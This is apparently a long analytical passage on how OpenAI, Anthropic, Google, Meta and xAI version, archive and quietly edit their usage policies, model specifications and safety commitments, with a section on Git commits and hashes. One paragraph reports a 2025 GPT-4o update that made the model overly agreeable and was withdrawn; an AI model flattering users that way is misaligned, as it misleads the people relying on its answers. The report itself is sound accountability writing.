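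This suggests that OpenAI meant the link as notice rather than as an archive. For most of October 2025, the usual address showed rules that did not yet apply, and customers needed the link to read the rules still in force. Once the new rules took effect, OpenAI apparently saw no further use for the link. It came back with the 2026 revision, but OpenAI could remove it again.

In 2025, the web address of OpenAI's old usage policy ended in "revisions/1". That text dates from January 2025, and the October 2025 rules replaced it. If OpenAI numbers its archived copies from one, this is the earliest copy in the series. The archive would then lack the texts behind the first eleven changelog entries, including those from before and after the January 2024 change, and anyone checking those entries would have to rely on copies that other people made.

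OpenAI was already archiving other documents by then. It has kept its *Business terms* (2023) from August of that year on a page marked as archived, and it did the same with the November 2023 terms. Perhaps its lawyers expected disputes over the contract rather than the usage policies, although a customer can lose access for breaking either.

The summaries have an even shorter history than the texts. The October 2025 page linked to a help-centre article with a numbered address, which now leads to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), so OpenAI has presumably overwritten its explanation of the 2025 rules. It certainly overwrote the October 2026 version of the article when the new rules took effect, but it kept all four points and changed mainly the title and the tense.

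The help centre also dates the article only by its age in hours or days ("22 hours ago"), so a reader who saves a copy without noting the day cannot tell later when OpenAI last edited it. The changelog's one sentence on the 2025 revision may be the only explanation of it left on OpenAI's site, and it is probably less specific than a summary would have been.

### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic explains each revision in its own post. It published *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October, five weeks before the new policy took effect on 12 November. Anthropic gave about a month's notice of the previous revision, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. It also offers to email people when it updates the policy.

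Old summaries also stay available. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, which describes a 2024 revision, still has its own address. Like OpenAI's article, it is hard to date, because it refers to "recent changes" without saying when they happened, and the help centre shows only how long ago the page was updated. Two versions of Anthropic's policy took effect in June 2024, twenty days apart. The summary probably describes the first, since it announces the policy's new name.

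Anthropic's archive goes back further than OpenAI's. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of Anthropic's usage policy, the oldest from September 2023. He also compares the newest version with the one it replaced, which provides a useful check on Anthropic's statement that most of the updates "are intended to clarify existing rules".

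Anthropic's usage policy used to say that the company might restrict customers if it learned that they had violated the policy. Now Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation. It added milder penalties at the same time, such as a warning. Anthropic's post about the changes opens with a list of the main ones, but the list omits the lower threshold for enforcement, although it affects every customer.

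Rijo also found that automatically generated content for publication was no longer on the list of high-risk uses. The high-risk rules previously required a news site that publishes articles written by Claude to have a human review them and to disclose that AI was involved, but they no longer require either. In the opening of its post, Anthropic describes its work on the high-risk rules as clarifying requirements "in areas like health and finance", so a publisher reading that description would have no reason to think the changes affected it.

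Anthropic also removed a ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting. In this case its post has a section on the election rules, headed "Refocusing our elections section", so a campaign consultant would know where to look for the change.

The two accounts differ most over the new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic says it combines rules from four parts of the old policy. Rijo reports a new ban on publishing misleading sites so that search engines and AI systems repeat their claims. They could both be right. The older rules against disinformation and fraud may well have covered such sites, but the policy now names the practice, so a marketing agency that had seen nothing about it in the old text would have reason to stop.

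Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps some requirements outside the policy. For instance, products that serve minors have to comply with guidelines in a support article. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers. It could change those guidelines or make such an agreement without issuing a sixth version of the policy.

### Google's prohibited use policy

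Google gives readers the least information about policy changes. As of August 2026, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) showed the line "Last modified: 17 December 2024" but no visible link to an earlier version. Google announced that revision in a blog post, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, but apparently on the day of the change, leaving customers no time to prepare.

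In the post, Google wrote that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. It also wrote that it was now "explicitly stating" that people may not use its tools for certain purposes, such as making non-consensual intimate imagery. Google may already have treated this as forbidden under a broader rule. Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* pointed out that Google allows exceptions in certain cases. Readers would need the old wording, not just Google's post, to tell whether those exceptions were new.

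The old wording survives in a copy of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), last modified on 14 March 2023, from the company's Chinese policy site. Its first rule covered "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". The 2024 version of the rule drops "malicious" and adds any other violation of applicable law or regulations. This is probably only a change of style, but readers would need both texts to judge.

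| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest revision | Effective 20 November 2026 | Effective 12 November 2026 | Modified 17 December 2024 |
| Notice | 30 days | 35 days | Apparently none |
| Summary | Changelog entry, plus a help-centre article that OpenAI reuses | Separate post for the revision | Blog post |
| Earlier texts | Previous version; series probably starts with the January 2025 text | All listed versions since September 2023 | No visible link |

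Google could do better, since it already archives other terms. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) has an "Archived versions" link beside the date, and the March 2023 text survives. Those terms have applied only to some business partners since May 2024, when Google moved the material into its general terms of service. Google apparently offers no such history of the rules that its users still have to follow.

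## What does keeping a model specification on GitHub add?

OpenAI keeps better records for the Model Spec, its behaviour specification, than for its usage policies. Since February 2025 it has published the Spec's source text on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Readers can compare any two versions recorded there, and if outsiders keep copies, OpenAI would find it hard to change the record unnoticed.

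### How Git records a change

GitHub is built on Git, a program that tracks changes to a folder of files, called a repository. The owner records a change by making a commit, which stores a snapshot of every file along with the author, the date, a short message and a reference to the previous commit.

Suppose the invented developer that promised to test its models "before every release" keeps its safety framework in a Git repository. It commits that text in January and changes the wording to "before major releases" in a March commit. Git can then produce a diff that shows the old line deleted and the new line added. Git computes diffs on request from saved snapshots, so a reader can compare any two versions, such as the first and the tenth, whereas Anthropic's redlines cover only the pairs that the company chose.

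Git identifies each commit by a hash, the kind of fingerprint that probably gives Anthropic's archived PDFs their file names. In simplified form:

*March ID = hash(March files + January ID + author + date + message)*

The March ID depends on the January ID, and the next commit's ID will depend on the March one. If the developer later changed "every" to "major" in the January text, that commit and every commit after it would get a new ID. A critic who had noted only the latest forty-character ID could then tell that someone had altered the history. A separate fingerprint for each PDF is weaker, because it would not show that a company had dropped a whole version from its list.

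The critic could not tell from the ID which words had changed. They would need a copy of the old repository to see that. Such copies are easy to make because downloading ("cloning") a repository normally includes its entire history. If the owner later rewrites the history, Git reports a "forced update" when someone with an old clone next checks for updates, and the clone still contains the original commits.

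SHA-1, the hash function that Git normally uses, has a known weakness. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, constructed two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method required preparing both files together, so a company could not use it to write a new text that matches the hash of an ordinary one it had already published. Git has since added a check for this attack.

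### What the owner can still do

The owner of a Git repository can replace its history with a "force push", which overwrites the public version. Someone who then read the list of commits for the first time would see no gap. GitHub keeps a log of pushes that includes forced ones, but few readers of a policy would think to check it. The owner can also delete the repository. In either case, outsiders can prove what happened only if one of them kept a copy or a commit ID.

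Commit dates are not reliable evidence of when a text was published. Git takes the date from the committer's computer, and the committer can set it to anything. A company could publish a text in April under a March date, and the hash would not reveal this because it only shows whether the commit has been changed since it was made. To prove when a text became public, a reader needs a record from outside the company, which is one reason to deposit copies or hashes of every policy with an independent body.

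The owner also decides how much goes into each commit. Programmers usually make many small commits, each with a message explaining its purpose, so that colleagues can follow them and undo them one at a time. A company can instead write its policy somewhere else, combine six months of edits into one commit and label it "update". The diff would still show every changed word, but readers would have to guess the reasons and work out which edits belonged together.

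### How OpenAI publishes the Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and created the GitHub repository for the second version. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (12 February 2025), the company dedicated the text to the public domain and said it planned to publish new versions on GitHub regularly. Because of the dedication, anyone may store and republish an old version without asking OpenAI, even if the company later regrets a passage.

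OpenAI says the repository contains the Spec's source text in markdown, a sample of test prompts and an archive of every released web version. Markdown is plain text with simple symbols for headings and emphasis, so software can compare two versions without the formatting problems of PDFs. The archive shows the pages as readers saw them, but it begins with the second release, so readers can't use it to compare the May 2024 Spec with its successor.

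A mirror of the repository from October 2025 showed three commits. OpenAI had published three dated releases since the move to GitHub, in February, April and September 2025, so it may have made one commit for each. If it kept to that pattern, the repository would have had seven commits after the release of 29 October 2026. More than seven would suggest that OpenAI also corrects the text between releases, or has published versions without announcing them.

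Because each release is a single commit, readers see finished versions but not the work that led to them. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that any employee can propose changes, that staff from many departments approve the final text, and that dozens of people have contributed wording. In a typical open-source project, a reader could look up who wrote a sentence and the reason they gave. Most of the iteration on the Spec probably happens inside the company, although OpenAI describes itself as iterating in public.

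In February 2025, OpenAI also decided to stop writing a blog post for every update and referred readers to the Spec's own website. It has since explained most releases in its *Model Release Notes*, a help-centre page, and has still written blog posts for several of them. The table covers releases from then up to August 2026.

| Release | Help-centre entry | Main changes named | Wording for the rest |
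|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | None | None | None |
| 12 September 2025 | Yes | New "root" level of rules above OpenAI's own instructions to the model; principles for agents; new style of refusal | "clarifications for consistency" |
| 27 October 2025 | Yes | Guidance on delusions and mania; new section on users' ties to other people; limited authority for the output of tools | "minor copy edits and clarifications" |
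| 18 December 2025 | Yes | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | "minor edits and clarifications" |
| 18 August 2026 | Yes | Relationships with teenage users; false premises; new section on capabilities and limits; removal of outdated guidance | "a few other small changes and copy edits" |

In its help-centre entry for September 2025, OpenAI explained that "platform" rules used to have the same authority as its own system messages (instructions it inserts into a conversation). These rules are now called "root" rules and rank higher, so a system message can no longer override them. OpenAI also referred to an "open-source changelog" with further changes, so the help-centre entry lists only some of them.

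Every entry in the table ends with a phrase that covers an unknown number of other edits. To check the "small changes" of August 2026, a reader would have to compare the new text with the December 2025 version. One named change, the removal of guidance for models that predate OpenAI's reasoning models, was probably harmless. An example OpenAI gave in March was a rule that models should show their work before answering a problem that involves calculation. Newer models learn to do this in training. Older ones should not lose the rule either, since OpenAI (2025) instructed models in the April 2025 Spec to follow the version they were trained on.

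Readers can also use the dated copies to check the log against the text. In the February and April 2025 copies, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some harmful instructions "require refusal or extra caution". By 27 October, OpenAI (2025) had changed this to "refusal or safe completion", where a safe completion is an answer that helps as far as is safe. OpenAI had logged a move to safe completion in September, so the log matches the text in this instance.

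The April 2025 release is the hardest to trace because it has no help-centre entry. Its dated copy is still online, so readers can compare it with the February copy to find any silent edits, meaning substantive changes that OpenAI did not list in the repository's changelog.

News of the Spec is easy to miss on OpenAI's help-centre page, *Model Release Notes*, because fourteen entries about new models, retirements and settings separate the Spec entries of December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI also edits old entries without marking the change. In the June 2026 copy, a coding tool would "offer you to switch" to a smaller model, and by August it would "offer you the option to switch". The correction is trivial, and the three Spec entries are the same in both copies, but a commit would record even a change this small.

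### The release of October 2026

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces OpenAI's large revision of 29 October 2026, which reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The post links to the dated copy of the Spec rather than the address that always shows the newest one, so the link should still lead to the right text after the next revision.

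A plain diff of this release would be hard to read. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The old name appeared in a large share of the rules, and a diff would mark all of them as changed. OpenAI also moved a lot of text, which Git normally shows as a deletion and an addition. With the markdown source, a reader can take a minute to replace "the assistant" with "GPT" throughout the old version before comparing, which removes many of the differences caused only by the new name.

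In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a comparison of the old and new Specs made for him in a separate document. He found the two similar in philosophy and practice, and thought most of the line edits were improvements, but he also found several changes that people who knew of the release only from the news would have missed.

| Subject | Newsroom America's summary of OpenAI's post | Mowshowitz's reading of the diff |
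|---|---|---|
| Side effects of a model's actions | Expanded guidance | The principle moved from root level to user level |
| Style | Most detailed guidance retired | The cuts affected whole sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious", though some of their content remains |
| Sources of risk | Not mentioned | A new list of three |
| Purpose of root-level rules | Not mentioned | Less emphasis on physical harm, more on private information and breaches of law |
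| "Red-line principles" | Not mentioned | No change |

The change to the principle on side effects is the most interesting. OpenAI introduced this principle in September 2025, telling models to minimise and disclose irreversible actions and to prefer reversible ones. Users can explicitly override a user-level rule but not a root-level one. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy a drive shared with colleagues, and not to bother reporting what it deletes. The agent would have grounds to report the deletions anyway if the principle were root-level, but probably not if it were user-level.

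Mowshowitz regretted the change, but reported that Anthropic's model Opus saw no functional difference, given what users could already ask for. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even in what looks like a test. Still, the colleagues with files on the drive have some reason to care which level the principle is on, so the change is probably substantive. OpenAI disclosed it in the changelog: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." That line omits the old level and the reason for the change. Someone who had read only about "expanded guidance" might well have assumed that the rule had become stricter.

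"Style" is a questionable label, as "clarify" was in the usage policies. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and the two sections he named used to have user-level authority, which is stronger than guideline-level authority. OpenAI could reply that it moved the ideas into its new value of care. Readers who have both texts can judge whether the replacement is as strong.

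The new list of risks is harder to classify. The old list began with "misaligned goals", which covered both a model that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up a desktop and one that a malicious website has misled. Its second item was "execution errors", such as a wrong medication dose. OpenAI now treats manipulation by third parties as a separate risk and groups the model's own failures together. Mowshowitz would have kept bad goals apart from bad execution. The list contains no direct instructions to a model, but it could affect how people at OpenAI, and perhaps the models themselves, interpret the rules that follow.

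He could also report that the red-line principles had not changed. Only a full comparison can establish this, because a changelog can leave edits out.

### Published rules and trained behaviour

OpenAI's argument that published rules force any change to be explicit is strongest for the parts of the Spec that bind the company itself. The red-line principles include a promise that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Elsewhere, the company commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI could abandon either promise only by breaking it or deleting it, and a deletion would be visible in the archive.

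A GitHub repository is a weaker record of how the models behave, which can change while the text stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Four days later it withdrew the update because the model had become overly agreeable. The newest Spec throughout was dated 11 April, so someone who followed only the repository would have missed the change. The Spec was still useful to critics, who could call the new behaviour a fault rather than a policy because the rules already discouraged flattery.

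OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec:

- Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec.
- No training process covers every situation that comes up in real use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

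OpenAI treats accidental contradictions between a model's behaviour and the Spec as serious bugs, but it may fix one by changing either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes reasonable, since a rule can turn out to be bad, though behaviour that broke the rules in May can then comply with them in June without any change to the model. Dated copies let a user who complained in May show which rule applied at the time.

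Comparing two versions of a model's weights doesn't give a readable account of what changed. In August 2024, OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that explaining exactly how a model's answers had changed was still a research problem. Tests are a partial substitute, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set that measures how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. The GitHub repository also contains test prompts, each tagged to the passage it is meant to check, so when OpenAI rewrites a passage, outsiders know which prompts to run again.

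Test results depend on which version of the Spec the tester uses. OpenAI found that newer models comply better, but acknowledged that a small part of the improvement came from measuring older models against more recent rules. An outsider with access to an old model could use the archive to test it against the rules of its time, but would first need to know which version OpenAI had trained it on. The help-centre entries for new models don't include this.

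The repository does not contain all of the rules. OpenAI noted in the April 2025 Spec that the public version "may not include every detail", so it can revise internal rules without a commit. Changes to product settings can also affect how ChatGPT behaves without a change to the Spec. When OpenAI introduced its protections for teenagers in December 2025, it planned to predict users' ages and to apply the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident. An adult could therefore get the teenager's version of ChatGPT because OpenAI had adjusted the age predictor.

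### Claude's constitution

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that companies around the world have begun to publish model specifications, although there is little independent guidance on how to write and maintain them.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. The first version, published in May 2023, was a list of short principles drawn partly from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that explains the reasoning behind the behaviour the company wants. A diff between the two would mark almost all of the text as changed. People generally tell them apart by date, whereas Anthropic numbers the versions of its safety framework. Like OpenAI, Anthropic dedicated the newer text to the public domain, so outsiders are free to archive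 it.

Even small edits to the constitution may be harder to interpret than edits to the Spec. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. When OpenAI moves a principle from root level to user level, a reader can work out who may now override it. If Anthropic rewrote a sentence about what honesty means for Claude, the change might affect thousands of situations or none, and a diff would do little to show which. Readers would depend much more on Anthropic's explanation of the edit, which Git would preserve only if someone had written it down.

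## Which safety commitments sit on pages with no version history?

Developers also make safety promises on ordinary web pages, such as trackers of voluntary commitments, introductions to a company's safety approach, and statements of principles. These pages rarely have a changelog or version number, though some list many promises. According to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, Anthropic's tracker, now part of its Transparency Hub, launched with 72 promises from the previous 16 months.

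### Five developers' pages

Anthropic keeps the best record of the five, but its labels and dates are not always reliable. In November 2026, its commitments page had a "last updated" date of 23 July and archived copies for each half-year since January 2025. The entry for January to June 2026 also had the label "July to December 2025", so readers had to open the file to see which period it covered. An older copy, probably the one for the first half of 2025, has the date 19 November 2024 at the top. But in that copy Anthropic mentions its Economic Index, a study of how people use AI across the economy, which it launched in February 2025, so somebody must have edited the page without changing the date.

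OpenAI's main safety page, *Safety at every step*, has no date, version number or link to an earlier text. A second page, dated 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), announces the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements. The framework itself is in a linked PDF, where OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update. The PDF has no version number or date, so after the first update readers may struggle to tell whether a saved copy is the old text or the new one.

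Google's *Our AI Principles* has no date, version number or link to an earlier text. The tracking service ConductAtlas has recorded no change to the page since it began saving copies. Yet ConductAtlas quotes a sentence about "robust mitigations" from September 2026 that is missing from a copy made in December 2025. Google may have added the sentence before ConductAtlas began saving copies, or one of the copies may be incomplete. A date on the page would help show which explanation is right.

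Meta has made its promises in several places. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the company wrote that it had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI and referred to its own "five pillars of responsible AI". It wrote that statement for one occasion, and an outside archive keeps a copy. Its responsible innovation page mixes promises, such as consulting the communities it builds for, with featured stories about its products. Meta announced its revised safety framework in a dated post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and gave the framework a new title, so someone searching for the old title could miss it.

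xAI does not seem to have a separate page of commitments. Fortune (2025) reports that it never publicly agreed to the White House commitments but did sign the ones from the Seoul summit. Its own promises are in its safety framework. The August 2025 text has a "last updated" line, while xAI (2025) put the date of the December text in its web address, and xAI (2026) did much the same for the June 2026 text. This is a modest but useful habit, because a new text gets a new address and does not overwrite the old one.

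| Page | Date | Version number | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments page | 23 July 2026 | None | Copies by half-year since 2025 |
| OpenAI's safety page | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's governance page | 28 May 2026 | None | None |
| Google's AI principles | None | None | No link, but the 2018 text is on Google's blog |
| Meta's post on its safety framework | 8 April 2026 | New title instead | Mentions the original framework |
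| xAI's safety framework | In the file name | Dates instead | At separate addresses |

### The White House commitments on Anthropic's hub

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to run security tests before releasing an AI system. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

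In early 2025, Anthropic removed these commitments from its hub, apparently without announcing it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that the missing commitments included promises to share information about AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. Separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse stayed on the page. The timing looked suspicious because President Trump had recently revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

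Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on X that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that Anthropic still followed the commitments. He wrote that it had caused some confusion and that the company was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech describes the removal as unintentional, but Clark does not say that in the words it quotes. Anthropic had restored the commitments to the hub by 28 August 2025, as the fourth item in a list of eight, without noting that they had been missing.

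The archive doesn't show the period when the White House commitments were missing. The copy with the wrong date also lists them as item four, so Anthropic must have saved it either before the removal or after the fix.

If Clark was right, Anthropic's commitments to the public never changed, and the removal was not a silent edit in the strict sense. But until he replied, readers of the hub could not tell whether Anthropic had made a mistake or withdrawn a commitment, so anyone who cared about the research on bias had good reason to ask.

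The archived copies also show smaller edits that seem to have attracted less attention:

- In early 2025, Anthropic wrote that it published a model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with "each new model release". By August this had become "each new model family release".
- Anthropic used to write that outside evaluators tested its models under settings that prevent the storage of content. By July 2026 it had added "when eligible".
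- In the early 2025 copy, Anthropic did not train its models on users' prompts or outputs by default. By July 2026, the page told customers that they could opt out of training.

The first edit resembles the invented developer's change from "every release" to "major releases". It looks less serious because Anthropic had already written elsewhere in the early 2025 copy that it published model cards only with new families, so the edit may just have removed a contradiction. The third edit is clearly substantive because it changes what happens to users who do nothing. The live page has no note of any of the three edits.

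### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google published its AI principles in a blog post in 2018, in which Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The post had seven objectives, followed by a list of four kinds of AI application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
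- weapons, and other technologies mainly intended to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Bicheno (2025) says the principles appear to have been a response to an employee revolt over Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify targets.

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Its blog post explaining the change, *Responsible AI*, put the new principles in the context of global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI, but did not mention the list's removal. Fortune published *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) the next morning. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and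 Alba, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson answered Bloomberg's request for comment by sharing the blog post.

Parts of the list survive in a weaker form. Google still wants the likely benefits of its AI to "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks, and it promises oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. But the current page has no equivalent of the promises on weapons and surveillance. Google could argue that its commitment to international law covers the worst surveillance, but that commitment doesn't cover the many weapons that are legal.

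Google left the 2018 post online and added a dated note at the top to tell readers that it had updated the principles and where to find the newest ones. The note did not describe the change, but anyone who found the post could compare the two texts. Nothing on the principles page showed a first-time reader that the list had ever existed. This is a fairly clear case of a silent but recoverable edit, since Google announced the new text without mentioning the most important change, the removal of the list.

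### Rotated links and false alarms

Companies have a practical reason for not keeping version histories of pages like these. They usually build the pages from a template, which adds menus, a footer and a list of recent posts to the written text. The list can change when the text hasn't, so a history of the whole page would include changes unrelated to the text.

OpenAI's governance page, for example, consists of a short announcement and three links under the heading "Keep reading". Between 6 July and 10 September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded at least eight changes to the page, none of which changed the announcement's wording. In several cases, OpenAI had published a new post, which went to the top of the list and replaced the oldest one. In July, ConductAtlas recorded that a button for listening to the article had disappeared.

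Other differences probably came from the way ConductAtlas saves the page. On 9 September, it recorded that the title line had disappeared and the word "Loading…" had appeared. The next day, it recorded the reverse. A copy from June also contains "Loading…", so whether the word appears may depend only on how much of the page has loaded when the software saves it.

The service's summaries make these differences sound more important than they are. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI "updated its Frontier Governance Framework" on 21 July by modifying a sentence in the document's "reference section". The framework has no such section, and the change was to the list of links. ConductAtlas also identifies the wrong link as removed. It reports that a new post replaced one about teenagers' access to AI, but the post about teenagers had moved down one place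 and was still there in the copy that ConductAtlas used for its next comparison, in August. A post about a bug bounty had dropped off the end of the list.

ConductAtlas rated the July change as editorial and low in severity. It sells same-day alerts about policy changes, so it has some reason to report as many as it can. On its page about Google's principles, it discloses that a model wrote the summary and that no person had read it. Its side-by-side comparisons are more useful than its summaries because readers can check them against the companies' own pages.

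More seriously, all of these comparisons cover the announcement and not the PDF that contains the framework. If OpenAI replaced the PDF without changing the link, the comparisons would show no change. A subscriber to the alerts could therefore receive eight false alarms in ten weeks and still miss a real amendment.

OpenAI's main safety page shows similar noise. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had reorganised the page around three headings, "Teach", "Test" and "Share", but the older text has the same headings. The three sentences that ConductAtlas counted as new came from a notice, "Your browser does not support the video tag", which the software had saved three times. In November the page still had the same three headings and descriptions.

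One of the three changes that ConductAtlas lists for this page did affect the wording. On 28 May, OpenAI added descriptions for three categories of risk, probably deepfakes, bias and elections, since each now has a short statement of what OpenAI does, while child safety and private information have only a heading and a link. The statements are mild, such as "Rigorously evaluating content to avoid reinforcing biases or stereotypes", but they are among the few things on the page that a critic could hold OpenAI to. ConductAtlas rated this change low, as it did the swapped links in August, so someone skimming the ratings would have had no reason to open it.

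Comparing only the main text and ignoring titles, menus and lists of links would have removed nearly all the false alarms on OpenAI's governance page, but it could also have hidden real changes. The White House commitments were an entry in a list near the foot of Anthropic's hub, just above the "Related content" links, so a filter that discarded lists could easily have discarded them too. Changes to links can also matter. In August, the link to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, disappeared from OpenAI's featured list. OpenAI was probably just making room for newer posts, but the change made the policy slightly harder to find.

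### Is the binding text somewhere else?

A company could defend the lack of version histories by pointing out that these pages are summaries, and that a reader who needs the exact promise should go to the policy itself. It could also argue that a log of every edit to an introductory page would mostly record new links and videos, and might give a page of general sentiments more authority than the company intended.

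This defence works well for OpenAI's safety page, because it contains few definite promises and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a version number and a date on its first page. The defence also works for Anthropic's edit about training on users' data, because the rules that apply to a customer are in the terms of service and the privacy policy, and the hub refers readers to both.

The White House commitments exist in a fixed text that Anthropic cannot edit, and the government's web archive still has the version from September 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies state that they intend the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Deleting a line from a company's site does not change that text, but readers can't learn from it whether Anthropic still follows the commitments or thinks new regulations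 have replaced them. They can't learn this from Anthropic's safety framework either, because it covers catastrophic risks and not research on bias. The company reported on these commitments on its hub, so readers would also look there to find out whether they still applied.

The defence fails for Google because its principles were not a summary of some other policy. Google pointed out in its 2025 announcement that its product policies and terms of use still contained prohibitions, but those are mainly rules for customers. Rules that can stop a customer from using Gemini to plan an attack don't stop Google from building a targeting system for an army. Google's Frontier Safety Framework has version numbers, but it covers dangerous capabilities in the company's models, not the kinds of work Google will turn down. The promise on weapons does not seem to have been in any versioned document, and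 its full wording is still on Google's site only because the company left a seven-year-old blog post online.

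## Do these records prevent silent edits?

Google removed its promise on weapons from a page that never had a changelog. OpenAI and Anthropic kept changelogs for the policies in the next three cases, from 2024 and 2025, but each time the company's published summary left out a promise it had weakened. In the third case, Anthropic had recorded the change in a second log, which a journalist missed.

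### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new text told customers not to use the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military. In the changelog, OpenAI wrote that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

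The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days after OpenAI made it. Other outlets followed, and Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quoted both the changelog entry and the deleted words.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote that the goal of the update was "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

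The second email makes it hard to call the edit stylistic. A defence ministry official would have understood from the new wording that they could ask about uses the old wording seemed to refuse, though OpenAI could argue that it never meant the old ban to cover defensive work and was only removing a misunderstanding. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a "distinct difference" between a text that clearly disallowed military use and one that stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower word "weapons" could still let OpenAI support military operations that didn't involve developing weapons.

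A redline would have shown the deletion, but not prominently, because OpenAI had rewritten much of the page at the same time. A reader who knew what to look for could have searched the redline for "military", but the changelog entry, though correctly dated, gave readers no reason to do so.

In late 2026, OpenAI's log still had the same sentence, although its spokesperson had given a journalist a better explanation almost three years earlier. The current rules ban the use of OpenAI's services for weapons, "including conventional weapons", and require approval for national security work. A customer who reads them today can't tell that these restrictions replaced a flat ban.

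### Tests on fine-tuned models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much fuller changelog. The April 2025 version lists twelve "key changes" and gives reasons for several, but one entry poorly describes what happened to a testing promise.

The promise was about fine-tuning, extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In the original framework, OpenAI said it would test for dangerous capabilities on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". For example, it would train a copy to help with biological weapons and then measure how much help it gave. Someone who stole the model could fine-tune it the same way, so a test without this step may underestimate the danger.

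In the April 2025 text, OpenAI instead promises to test a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". Fine-tuning appears only as an example of what OpenAI should do "if the weights will be released". A model that rarely refuses is still useful to test, but it may be less capable than one trained for the purpose. The framework treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that can require a new assessment, but it does not say that OpenAI would have to fine-tune the model for that assessment.

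In the sixth item of the changelog, which covers this part of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it was providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and that it would "consider a range of techniques". It did not mention that one technique was no longer required.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed within a day that the change was missing from the list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote his post on X: "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." Adler added that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that OpenAI hadn't strictly had to update it. Goldman and Kahn report no reply from OpenAI on fine-tuning. Mowshowitz warned more generally in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete."

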